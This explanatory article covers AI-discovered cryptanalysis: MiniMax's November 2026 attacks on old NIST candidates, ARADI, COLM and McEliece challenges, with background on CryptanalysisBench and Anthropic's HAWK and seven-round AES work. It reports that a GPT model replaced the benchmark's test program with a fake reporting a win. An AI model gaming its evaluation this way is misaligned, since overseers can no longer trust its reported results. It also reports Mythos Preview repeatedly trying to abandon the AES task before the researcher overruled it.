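# MiniMax's internal model and its part in the company's November 2026 cryptanalysis research

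## Cryptanalysis, and what counts as a working attack

MiniMax's Internal Model (MIM) is an unreleased research model from the Chinese AI company MiniMax. In a post dated 20 November 2026, *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, MiniMax announced attacks on a range of cryptographic designs and credited the model with finding them. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that the company attributes the findings primarily to MIM and says its research team organized and verified them. This division of labor is worth establishing because, until recently, a small community of human specialists did this kind of work, and nobody outside MiniMax can run MIM to see what it does alone.

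MiniMax makes language models and systems that generate video, speech and music. Yan Junjie, a former executive at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, founded it in Shanghai in early 2022, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MiniMax*. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026, after an offering that raised about US$619 million. The company has published the weights, or trained parameters, of several of its language models so that others can run them, but it has not published MIM's.

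### What cryptanalysts attack

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in the design of ciphers, hash functions, signatures and similar schemes. Designers normally publish how a scheme works, and only the keys are secret. The cryptanalyst therefore knows the full design and looks for a way to do something it should prevent.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short output of fixed length, called the digest. Software uses the digest to stand in for the message, so a program that signs a long contract actually signs the contract's digest. This is safe only as long as nobody can produce a collision, a pair of different messages with the same digest. An attacker who could produce one could get a signature on a harmless document and attach it to a harmful one. In *Hash Functions*, the US standards agency NIST therefore expects collisions to be computationally infeasible to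 find in any hash function it approves.

A block cipher encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, using a secret key that sender and receiver share. The best known is AES, which NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines for 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. AES scrambles each block by repeating a short sequence of steps, called a round, 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on key length. A related family, authenticated encryption, also attaches a tag to each encrypted message so that the receiver can detect tampering.

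Ciphers of this kind work only if both sides already hold the same key. Public-key encryption removes that requirement, because anyone can encrypt with the recipient's public key and only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. In practice, the public key often protects a fresh random secret, which then serves as the key for a faster cipher. Designs for this purpose are called key encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs). With a digital signature, the owner of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

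Public-key schemes are the more delicate of these constructions. They need a mathematical operation that is fast in one direction and very hard to reverse without secret information called a "trapdoor". In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) observes that people have found only a handful of suitable problems, and argues that too few researchers have studied even the old ones to be certain that no good attacks remain. Green expects block ciphers and their relatives to hold up better because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle.

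The most complete break is key recovery, in which an attacker works out a secret key from information they are allowed to see. Forgery means producing a valid signature or authenticated message without the secret key. Cryptographers define these goals as games with exact rules. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models' ability to attack 191 schemes, turns the games into software. One program holds the secrets and answers only the questions the rules permit, and the attacker's program has to win against it.

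Some games have a more modest goal, such as telling which of two messages an encrypted text contains. An attacker who guesses will win that game half the time, so a single win doesn't show that an attack works. Fluri and colleagues require at least 17 wins out of 20, which guessing would produce in about one of every thousand sets of 20.

### Hard to find, quick to check

Finding an attack can take far more computation than checking one. For example, a hash function with a 256-bit output has 2^256 possible digests and an unlimited supply of possible messages, so collisions must exist. The generic way to find one is to hash many different messages and look for a repeated digest. This method works against any hash function, however well designed.

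After hashing *q* messages, the searcher has about *q*²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^256. A match becomes likely once *q*² is about 2^256, or *q* is about 2^128. This is why NIST rates a hash function's collision strength at half its output size, which is 128 bits for SHA-256.

The number 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second would need 3.4 × 10^29 seconds, or roughly 10^22 years, to compute that many. That is nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe. A billion such machines would still need about 10^13 years.

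Anyone with a laptop can check a claimed collision immediately by hashing both messages and comparing the results. The result doesn't depend on how the messages were found or whether the person who supplied them is trustworthy. Checks for the other goals are similar. A forged signature must pass the scheme's public verification routine, and a recovered key must decrypt the encrypted messages.

MiniMax gives this as a reason for testing language models on cryptanalysis, writing that an attack script "either recovers the target secret or it does not". Green has a similar view of attacks that run. In Green's experience, AI models can produce real results but are much better at producing misleading ones that look real, so a claim that anyone can test by running a program saves experts a great deal of time. But running the program does not show who devised the attack or whether it is new.

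### Practical and theoretical attacks

A cryptanalyst tries to find an attack that takes fewer operations than the generic search. Cryptographers express the number of operations as a power of two, so a claim of 128 bits of security means, roughly, that no attack takes fewer than 2^128 operations. Fluri and colleagues give the example of an attack that takes 2^90 operations against a scheme with a 128-bit claim. That is about 275 billion times less work than the designers claimed an attack would need, but still far too much for anyone to carry out. An attack is practical only if it can run to completion on real hardware, so this one is theoretical.

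The hash function SHA-1 was broken in theory years before it was broken in practice. Its digests are 160 bits long, so a generic collision search takes about 2^80 evaluations. In 2005 cryptographers published a collision attack that was expected to take 2^69, which was still too many to carry out. Twelve years later Google (2017) announced an actual collision. The computation needed about nine quintillion SHA-1 evaluations (2^63), with 6,500 years of processor time for its first phase and 110 years of graphics-processor time for its second. It was more than 100,000 times faster than brute force. NIST had already deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, partly because of the theoretical attack.

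The table below compares the computation that some of these attacks require. The AES figures come from Fluri and colleagues and predate an improvement that the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026. The amount of work in an "operation" varies by row, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Operations | Example | Time at a billion operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | Best attack on AES cut down to 5 rounds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
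| 2^40 | Best attack on AES cut down to 6 rounds | 18 minutes |
| 2^63 | The SHA-1 collision of 2017 | About 290 years |
| 2^90 | A theoretical attack on a 128-bit scheme | About 39 billion years |
| 2^100 | Best attack on AES cut down to 7 rounds | About 40 trillion years |
| 2^128 | Generic collision search, 256-bit hash | About 10^22 years |

An organization with thousands of machines could run an attack in the third row, but nobody could run one from any row below it. The exact boundary depends on budget. Fluri and colleagues treat anything beyond 2^60 as infeasible.

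The AES rows also show why cryptanalysts spend so much time on weakened ciphers. Full AES has at least 10 rounds, and no known attack comes close to breaking it, so researchers measure progress by the number of rounds they can defeat. Security grows unevenly with the number of rounds. The best attack on six rounds takes minutes, while the best attack on seven is impossible to carry out. An attack on "reduced-round" AES therefore does not threaten data that AES protects today. The same caution applies when MiniMax reports extending the number of attacked rounds on a recent block cipher. Designers of public-key schemes similarly publish challenge puzzles with smaller parameters than they recommend for real use, so that researchers can test attacks on them.

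Theoretical attacks are also much harder to verify. Nobody can run them, so specialists have to check an argument on paper. Computer-checked proofs help, but Green cautions that an expert often still has to confirm that the theorem is the right one. Long before language models entered the field, researchers at Graz University of Technology graded attacks on hash functions and kept a separate category for those with a worked example. Their *Cryptanalysis Categories* gives the reason that such examples "improve the confidence in an attack".

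### Design flaws and implementation bugs

People who submit a scheme to a competition also submit a reference implementation, which is code that shows how the scheme works. An attack can exploit a flaw in the mathematical design or a mistake in that code. A design flaw affects every correct implementation, so the only remedy is to change the scheme or abandon it. If the mistake is in the code, a programmer can fix it, and the scheme remains as strong as before.

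Fluri and colleagues describe one such bug in the reference code of a hash function called Twister, where a pointer error made the program skip parts of the message. The error is unrelated to Twister's mathematics. They also found cases in between, in which the written specification left out a detail that matters for security, so a programmer could follow it faithfully and still write an insecure program. They count these as findings about the scheme, but not as flaws in its core design.

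A program that checks attacks cannot show whether an attack exploits a flaw in the design or a bug in the code. A signature forged using a typing error passes verification just as one forged using a deep mathematical discovery does, so somebody has to read the attack to determine which it used. MiniMax's post describes cryptanalysis as work on the design itself, as distinct from hunting for coding bugs. But its results include more than a dozen bugs in reference code as well as attacks on designs, and the two kinds of finding deserve different weight as evidence of what MIM can do.

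### Candidates and standards

According to TechNode, MiniMax's published work concerns research designs, historical competition candidates and challenge parameters. MiniMax did not attack RSA, a widely used public-key system from the 1970s, or the NIST standards, such as AES and SHA-256, that make up most of the schemes people rely on every day.

A NIST candidate is a design entered in one of the agency's open competitions. Four matter here: those for AES (1997–2000), the hash standard SHA-3 (2008–2012), lightweight cryptography for small devices (2019–2023), and post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers (since 2016). Cryptographers spend years attacking the entries, and most are eliminated. In the SHA-3 competition, NIST received 64 submissions, accepted 51 for the first round, kept 14 for the second and five for the last, and chose Keccak as the winner in October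 2012. The post-quantum candidate SIKE reached the fourth round before researchers found a practical attack on it.

A break of an adopted standard would at once affect every system that uses it and might expose messages encrypted years earlier, while an attack on a candidate that was not adopted puts no user at risk. Replacing a standard takes years because it is built into hardware and firmware as well as software.

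Candidates and standards also differ in how hard people have tried to break them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes AES as having received more scrutiny than almost any other encryption algorithm. By contrast, Fluri and colleagues note that some designs that left a competition early have no known break because few cryptographers looked for one. They add that practical attacks on these designs may well exist, perhaps using techniques newer than the designs. Fifteen years without a known break is therefore weaker evidence of a candidate's strength than it sounds, and breaking such a candidate is weaker evidence of the attacker's skill.

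Two of MiniMax's headline targets, the hash functions Waterfall and Blender, belong to this group. Neither got past the first round of the SHA-3 competition. *The SHA-3 Zoo*, TU Graz's catalog of attacks on the entries, already lists a collision attack against each. MiniMax acknowledges the earlier work on Waterfall and describes it as purely theoretical. It writes that Blender's full-round collision resistance had been unbroken since submission, which fits the Graz catalog only if "unbroken" means that nobody had produced an actual collision.

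## July 2026: a benchmark for AI cryptanalysis and Anthropic's first results

Two publications from July 2026 help in judging what MiniMax reported four months later. CryptanalysisBench tests language models working without human help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks on harder targets, which the model Claude Mythos Preview developed over several days while researchers steered it. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Anthropic are among the benchmark's eight authors and also wrote the paper on one of the attacks.

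### What CryptanalysisBench contains

Fluri and colleagues work at ETH Zurich, Anthropic, Tel Aviv University, the University of Haifa and TU Berlin. They took 183 of their 191 schemes from the four NIST competitions: 15 block ciphers from the AES competition, 50 hash functions from SHA-3, 55 authenticated-encryption schemes from the lightweight competition and 63 public-key schemes from the post-quantum process. AES is the only NIST winner they included. The other eight schemes are six production ciphers, the textbook cipher FEAL-4, and AIMer, a signature scheme from a Korean competition.

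Tier 1 contains 49 schemes for which cryptographers had published practical attacks. A model that does well there can at least reconstruct known work. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes for which Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack, apart from four whose known attacks run too slowly for Tier 1. Competition entries make up 136 of these, including AES and MiniMax's later targets Waterfall and Blender. The other six are the production ciphers ChaCha, Katan-32, Present-80, Simon, Speck and Skinny. These six and AES form a "challenge set" of seven, which leaves 135 ordinary Tier 2 schemes.

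Some Tier 2 schemes may have no practical attack, so testing them only at full strength would show little. Each scheme therefore also comes in three weakened versions, which should take roughly 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60 and 2^60 to 2^80 operations to break. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 proposed how to weaken most of the schemes. Its changes sometimes introduced flaws unrelated to a scheme's design, and Fluri and colleagues count attacks on those flaws separately. For the challenge ciphers, they also include a version that only a theoretical attack can break. For AES, this version has seven rounds, and Anthropic's researchers attacked the same version.

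### How a model takes the test

The model receives the scheme's source code, documentation and a sandboxed computer with eight processor cores and 20 GB of memory. It has two hours to study the code, choose a security goal and write an attack script. It may use the internet to install software but not to look up the scheme or attacks on it, and Fluri and colleagues checked the logs afterwards. A separate program then runs the script against new secrets for up to two more hours. Each model made two attempts at every task, and a scheme counts as broken if either attempt succeeded.

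Nobody intervenes during a run, but the standard instructions steer the model beforehand. They open with a long argument that the work is legitimate research and that refusing would be a mistake. They ask the model to work from first principles rather than recall published attacks, and tell it that the scheme can be broken efficiently, though nobody knows whether this is true of most Tier 2 schemes at full strength. Even with these instructions, Fluri and colleagues could not test two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, because the models' safeguards blocked the work.

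In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model took control of the program running the test and replaced it with a fake that reported a win. The automatic scoring program accepted the false result.

### How the first models did

They tested five models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the open-weight GLM-5.2. The full-strength counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages, which are consistent with a total of 135 schemes.

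| Model | Tier 1 (of 49) | Tier 2, any version (of 142) | Tier 2, full strength (of 135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |

The paper's abstract gives the full-strength result as 6 to 12 schemes, and Schneier (2026) repeats this figure in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*. The weakest of the five models broke 6 schemes and the best broke 12.

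Between them, the models broke 14 different schemes at full strength, ten of them through bugs in the reference code rather than flaws in the design. Blender was one of the ten, so a model had already broken its code, though not its design, months before MiniMax's announcement. Two more, LIMA and DAGS, had specifications that left out something important. Only SpoC and KINDI had design flaws. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover SpoC's full 128-bit key, and Mythos 5 found an error in the published security proof for KINDI. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw. No model broke full-strength Waterfall in these runs, but Mythos 5 broke the hardest of its three weakened versions.

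When Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, its Tier 1 score rose from 42 to 47, and its full-strength Tier 2 score rose from 12 to 21. Most of the nine additional full-strength breaks again exploited bugs in the code. Across all versions of the Tier 2 schemes, the model solved 57 tasks in the longer run that it had failed in the shorter one. In about 49 of them, it had already found the weakness within two hours but ran out of time to build or finish the attack. A Tier 2 score such as the one MiniMax gives for MIM is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the model had and how many of its successful attacks exploited code bugs.

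It is also hard to tell whether a model discovered an attack or remembered it. Nearly all the Tier 1 attacks are old and public, and models sometimes named them immediately. Fluri and colleagues included AIMer as a check, because the efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. They varied how many samples of data about the secret a model could request, since having fewer samples makes the task harder. The published attack works with 11 samples. Two models recovered the secret with 25, but none did with 15 or 11, and none reproduced the published method. This suggests that the models can work out simpler attacks themselves, though the check covered only one scheme.

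Mythos 5 broke 42 schemes on Tier 1, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none. Schneier calls the results early but worth watching. Anthropic presents the HAWK and AES attacks as projects separate from the benchmark that used Mythos Preview, not the Mythos 5 model in the table, though Schneier describes them as products of the benchmark.

### HAWK: sixty hours with occasional guidance

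HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its designers submitted it to an additional call for signatures that NIST opened in 2022. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK was the only one based on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. HAWK was still a candidate, so no deployed system depended on it.

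The attack recovers a HAWK secret key from the public key with far less work than the designers expected. Straznickas and Weis estimate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that it reduces the work for HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use, from 2^150 elementary operations to at most 2^108, a factor of about four trillion. For HAWK-1024, the estimate falls from 2^288 to 2^182. Even 2^108 operations are far more than anyone can carry out. The designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security, which Anthropic notes would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The attack does not apply to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardizing.

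The attack is theoretical at the two larger sizes but practical against HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a challenge. Straznickas and Weis recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on one 96-core server. Their program then confirmed each key by signing a message with it and verifying the signature with HAWK's reference implementation. They did not attempt HAWK-512.

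The one researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together in a sandbox, with access to mathematical software and published papers. Anthropic describes the human input as mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The central idea came from an exchange between two copies. One dismissed it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and after further messages both accepted it. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of model use.

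Straznickas and Weis divide the credit similarly, writing that most of the mathematical discoveries were AI-assisted and that their part was mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work".

Mythos Preview's attack built on work by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who had shown that HAWK would be much easier to attack if someone could find a certain hidden symmetry. The model found a suitable one. Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) submitted a separate analysis, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, to a public archive on 25 June, a month before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they reviewed it. Straznickas and Weis thank the designers in particular for help in crediting earlier work properly, which they say AI assistance makes more difficult. A model that has read hundreds of papers may combine their ideas without recording where each came from,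 so even when an attack demonstrably works, it can be unclear how much of it is new.

### Seven-round AES: the model wanted to stop

The second project improved an attack on a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven. The best earlier attack using the same amount of data, from 2013, took about 2^99 operations. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini estimate that the new attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, depending on how they count the work, which gives the headline speedup of 200 to 800 times.

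The speedup applies only to the computation. Both attacks also need the victim to encrypt about 2^105 blocks chosen by the attacker, all under one key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an independent explanation of the result, estimates that sending this much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that data was already the bottleneck, so the attack's overall complexity at this setting hasn't changed. They also give a version that balances data, time and memory, which lowers the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. Neither version affects full AES.

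For this project, Anthropic published the researcher's messages to the model, including typing errors. They show that Mythos Preview repeatedly tried to give up or do something easier. In the first runs, it declined to pursue the problem because it judged it too difficult, not for safety reasons. It replied that AES was the most-studied block cipher in existence and that there was "nothing easy to find".

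The researcher answered that models tend to assume the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and that they need a lot of prompting. The model rewrote the software that managed its work so that it would look for new ideas, and found some that helped against six rounds. The researcher then asked why it shouldn't attack seven rounds, since the aim was to beat existing methods.

Over the next three days the researcher sent three more substantive messages. A few hours in, when the model was still looking for simple attacks, the researcher told it to look for new ones. By the next morning the model proposed switching to a different cipher, and the researcher wrote "no we don't want to change the targets". That night the researcher told it again to ignore easy results. Three days later the model found the main idea, and over a few more days it refined the attack into the version in the paper.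 By then it had produced about a billion tokens (word fragments), again at a cost of about $100,000.

None of these five messages contains any cryptography, so for the mathematics, the evidence supports Nasr and Carlini's statement that a language model discovered the improvements "completely autonomously". But the researcher chose the cipher and the number of rounds, set the standard for what counted as a result, and overruled the model when it tried to stop or change course. Without those decisions, the project would probably have ended with a report that there was nothing to find. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* similarly describes the model as a tool that did substantial work but did not decide to study AES or to publish.

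### Checking an attack that nobody can run

An attack that takes 2^89 operations cannot be run in full, so Nasr and Carlini tested it in parts. They used a computer-checked proof for one part of the argument and large experiments for others. They ran the complete attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. Trying every key would have been much faster there, so this tested only whether the parts work together. They also timed the calculations that the old and new attacks repeat most often, to confirm that the speedup holds on a real computer.

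The test closest to the real target used full-size, seven-round AES-128. According to *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, the researchers recovered all 50 keys they had planted. They skipped the two parts of the attack that are too large to run and supplied the results those parts should have produced. This is good evidence that the remaining steps work, but the claim about the total resources the attack needs still depends on calculation and extrapolation from smaller experiments.

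Checking the results took much more human time than finding them. Anthropic reports that the model took about a week to develop the AES attack, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. They spent several hundred hours learning the relevant cryptography, validating the claims and preparing the paper. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because a program could recover a key and test it.

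Mythos Preview later found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed about 2^86 operations. Anthropic had studied the LEA attack for less time than the one on AES, but was "much more confident" that it was correct because it could pick a random key and check that the attack recovered it.

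### What Anthropic disclosed

The record is most complete for AES. Anthropic released the researcher's five messages, code for the experiments, and the model's reasoning from the session in which it found the main idea. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, called the published prompts the best part of the announcement.

Anthropic's post describes the human guidance in the HAWK work as project management but does not reproduce it, so readers have to take that description on trust. Straznickas and Weis released a program that carries out the attack against HAWK-256 and checks the answer, so readers can verify the attack themselves.

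The $100,000 for each of the two results covers use of the model but not the researchers' time, which for AES included those several hundred hours of checking. Anthropic lists several other ciphers on which Mythos Preview made progress, but it doesn't say how many targets the model tried without success, so the record doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

Even with these gaps, it is the closest available comparison for MiniMax's account of MIM. It gives the model's running time and cost, identifies where people intervened and, for AES, reproduces what they wrote.

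## What MiniMax reported in November 2026

MiniMax's English post about its results is dated 20 November 2026, and TechNode reports that the company released the technical papers and supporting code the same day. MiniMax announced the same results in Chinese on the evening of Sunday 22 November, through its official account on the messaging service WeChat, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), in *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果*. Chinese news sites covered the announcement that night, so many reports give the later date.

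The release contains eight analysis reports with code that runs the attacks, according to *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan. On 26 November, the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone published a longer press account of the work, *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案* (Gao, 2026). Many of the detailed figures for the newer designs and the public challenges come from these two articles.

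MiniMax sorts its results by type of target. Some targets are old competition entries from CryptanalysisBench, the July test of 191 schemes. Others are mostly recent designs that had passed peer review or won a competition. The rest are public puzzles based on mathematical problems that cryptographers have studied for years. MiniMax's running times are for the finished attack programs and exclude the time MIM took to develop them.

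### Old NIST candidates

MiniMax writes that it used the same setup as Fluri and colleagues to evaluate MIM on Tier 2 of CryptanalysisBench, which consists of schemes with no known practical attack. The table shows the four attacks on designs that the company lists first, followed by one on faulty code.

| Scheme | Type | What MIM achieved | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 | Hash function | Collisions at all output lengths | 0.045 seconds on one core |
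| Blender-256 | Hash function | Collisions with all rounds in place | 0.36 to 2.3 seconds on one core |
| LOCKER | Post-quantum encryption | Recovery of the shared secret, all parameter sets | 2 seconds |
| ROLLO-I-128 | Post-quantum encryption | Recovery of an equivalent secret key | About 6 seconds on one core |
| DRS | Post-quantum signature | Forgery through a code bug, all parameter sets | 0.1 to 0.8 seconds |

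**Waterfall-256.** A processor core can carry out only about 2^27 basic operations in 0.045 seconds, whereas a generic search takes 2^128 hashes. The attack works at every output length Waterfall offers, so choosing a longer digest would not have protected a user. Gao gives 3.5 milliseconds for the fastest collision and just under 0.05 seconds for a more stable version, so MiniMax appears to have used the more cautious figure as its headline.

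None of the five models that Fluri and colleagues tested in July broke Waterfall at full strength, so MIM got further with it than any of them. But Waterfall left its competition early, and as with other such candidates, the 18 years without a practical break are weak evidence of how difficult the attack was to find.

**Blender-256.** This result is more informative because earlier models had already attacked Blender-256 by an easier route. Blender's C reference code has bugs in how it handles 64-bit words, and MiniMax writes that earlier models exploited only those bugs.

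MiniMax reports that MIM found the bugs too, but also broke the underlying construction and produced collisions with all of Blender's rounds in place. Fixing the code would not stop that attack. CryptanalysisBench counts a scheme as broken in either case, so MIM could have passed the test with the bugs alone. The TU Graz catalog already lists an attack on the construction, so MiniMax's contribution is a program that produces actual collisions in about a second.

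**LOCKER and ROLLO-I** are public-key schemes whose security depends on related problems about error-correcting codes. Both entered NIST's post-quantum competition, and ROLLO reached the second round. MiniMax writes that neither had a practical key-recovery attack at full size.

The ROLLO-I-128 break gives an attacker more than the LOCKER break does. In LOCKER, MIM recovered the shared secret, which protects a single exchange between two parties, so an attacker would have to repeat the two-second computation for each exchange. In ROLLO-I-128, MIM started from the public key and recovered an equivalent secret key, which works as well as the original but may not be identical to it. An attacker could use it to decrypt every message sent to the key's owner. Faisal describes both results as key recovery, but MiniMax's wording supports that description only for ROLLO.

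Memory had been a large part of the obstacle. MiniMax reports that the main table of numbers in the LOCKER attack shrank from 42 petabytes, enough to fill tens of thousands of home hard drives, to 58 megabytes. Gao reports that the ROLLO-I-128 attack needed less than 2 megabytes of memory and says the target was the 2019 version of the scheme. Gao also gives more precise times: 1.15 seconds for LOCKER-I, using 12 processor threads, and 5.97 seconds for ROLLO-I-128 on one core.

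Before attacking the two schemes, MIM patched memory errors in their reference code, so the breaks do not depend on those errors. MiniMax presents the breaks as attacks on the mathematics. Gao adds that MIM tried a general version of its approach on 27 configurations and set new records on 14 of them. A record is not necessarily a practical break. Gao's figures are among the few in accounts of the work that include the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

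**Bugs in reference code.** MiniMax also reports more than a dozen previously unreported implementation bugs in Tier 2 schemes. The simplest is in DRS, a signature scheme that entered the first round of the post-quantum competition. Its programmers had mistyped one logical operator in the routine that checks signatures. MIM used the error to forge signatures that the official code accepts, using only the public key and no genuine signatures.

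MiniMax names nine other schemes with bugs. For seven of them, it describes the error but doesn't give a completed attack or a running time, so it has not shown that all nine are broken.

### No total score

MiniMax's November post does not give a total score for Tier 2. The company introduces its results with "Examples include" and then describes individual schemes. Faisal also notes that the post reports selected successes but not how many schemes resisted attack.

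This makes it hard to compare MIM with the models that Fluri and colleagues tested. The best of those, Claude Mythos 5, broke 12 Tier 2 schemes at full strength, or 21 with more time. MiniMax's examples are four attacks on designs, plus bugs in the code of ten other schemes. If all of these counted as breaks, MIM would have at least 14. The true total could be lower, because some of the bugs might not pass the benchmark's test, or higher, because MiniMax may have left out other successes. Gao writes that MIM exceeded the July range of 6 to 12 schemes but gives no number to support this.

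The examples do differ in kind from the July results. The July models together found design flaws in only two full-strength schemes, while MiniMax lists design attacks on four, all by one model. But a company choosing its best examples will naturally put design attacks first, and the proportion of design attacks among all of MIM's attempts might be quite different.

### Peer-reviewed and competition-winning designs

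Outside CryptanalysisBench, MiniMax targeted constructions from leading cryptography conferences and journals, and winners of competitions. This addresses one objection to the benchmark results, that many old NIST candidates had attracted little attention since their elimination. But peer review is a limited safeguard. Reviewers examine a design and the argument for its security, often over a few months, and rarely try to break it as persistently as cryptographers attack a finalist in a public competition.

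**COLM** is one of the authenticated-encryption schemes selected in CAESAR, an international competition that ended in 2019 and was separate from NIST's. Faisal reports that MIM forged authenticated ciphertexts on COLM after two encryption queries. This means that an attacker who gets the key's owner to encrypt two messages can then produce an encrypted message that the owner never made but that the receiver's software accepts as genuine.

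The number of queries matters more here than the running time, which Faisal does not give. Cryptographers had already published forgeries on COLM, but these required a demanding preparatory stage. They concluded that COLM was secure at most up to the "birthday bound", the point at which random values start to repeat. For a cipher with 128-bit blocks, this is about 2^64 operations. An attack that succeeds after two queries would be far more serious, if it applies to COLM as its designers specified it.

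**SBC-VOLE.** MIM also recovered keys from this signature scheme, according to Faisal. Its designers presented it at ASIACRYPT 2025, a major cryptography conference held that December. Experts had therefore reviewed it, but cryptographers had less than a year to attack the published version.

MiniMax reports attacking a record number of rounds of ARADI, a block cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2024 and that was designed for uses where encryption must add very little delay. Gao writes that earlier researchers could break at most five rounds, while MIM reached eight and recovered the full master key in as little as 2.4 seconds on one core.

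Gao also reports that MIM set new records for theoretical attacks on nine to 12 rounds. If there were earlier records to beat, other researchers already had theoretical attacks on more than five rounds, so five must have been the limit only for practical attacks. The change from five to eight is best understood as an advance in practical attacks.

Attacking three more rounds is a large advance against a block cipher, because each additional round should make an attack much harder, as it does for AES. But the practical attack covers 8 of ARADI's 16 rounds, and the theoretical ones cover 12. A cryptographer told Gao that nobody can yet judge whether ARADI is thoroughly broken, because its designers have not published the criteria they used to choose its parameters. The cryptographer still thought the result had exposed a mathematical weakness in the cipher.

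### Public challenges

For its remaining results, MiniMax tried to solve instances of the hard mathematical problems that public-key schemes depend on, rather than find a mistake in a particular design. It worked on instances of sizes where a solution might be feasible.

Most of these results concern the McEliece encryption scheme, which is nearly 50 years old. Its public key is an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to repair damaged data, with its useful structure disguised. Anyone can encrypt with the code, but decrypting efficiently requires the hidden structure, which is the private key. There is no known efficient way to find that structure with a quantum computer, so the scheme became the basis of Classic McEliece, a post-quantum candidate.

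The TII McEliece challenge is a public set of puzzles from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi. In each puzzle, solvers are given a public key and try to recover the private one. The puzzles range from small instances to ones closer to real use, so progress through them is a rough measure of what practical attacks can break.

TechNode reports that MiniMax recovered 94 private keys, 55 of them for instances without a previously published solution. Gao calls those 55 the first solutions in the world. TechNode's wording is safer, since someone may have solved a puzzle without publishing the answer. The other 39 keys were not new, but they are useful for comparing the speed of MiniMax's program with earlier programs.

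A single program can solve many McEliece puzzles that differ mainly in size, so the count of 94 keys shows how much of the challenge the program can handle, not how many separate discoveries were made. The NIST candidates each have their own design and need their own attack. Faisal gives times of 1.8 to 5.36 seconds on a 64-core server for the instances in MiniMax's speed comparison. The company's largest claimed improvement is 43,400-fold, but that figure depends heavily on which earlier program is used as the baseline.

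None of this is a practical attack on Classic McEliece at the sizes meant for real use. There was already some concern about the scheme before MiniMax's post. In October, *Classic McEliece* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that researchers now estimate key recovery would take less computation than the scheme's claimed security level implies, and that the German federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, advises against new deployments. It also noted that no practical attack exists. Those estimates are for full-size keys, whereas MiniMax's results are for the smaller challenge instances.

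MiniMax also worked on HAWK, the signature scheme that Anthropic had attacked in July. According to Faisal, Anthropic's computation took nearly four hours on a 96-core server, while MIM recovered an equivalent private key in 30 minutes on one core. If the cores are comparable, Anthropic's computation used up to about 770 times as much processor time. The comparison matches Anthropic's work on HAWK-256, the challenge version.

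By November, HAWK was no longer a candidate in NIST's process. Gao reports that its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic disclosed its attack. He says people had already found ways to attack both HAWK and the McEliece challenge, and credits MIM with making those approaches much faster. That takes mathematical skill as well as good programming, but it is different from finding an unknown flaw, as MIM is said to have done in Blender.

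### Standards in use

The attacks do not affect the standards that protect most communications today. IT Home's *MiniMax 利用最新内部模型破解多个密码学前沿方案* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the findings leave AES, RSA and SHA-256 secure. NetEase's *MiniMax公布AI4S研究成果* (2026) gives the same assurance about current mainstream standards in general.

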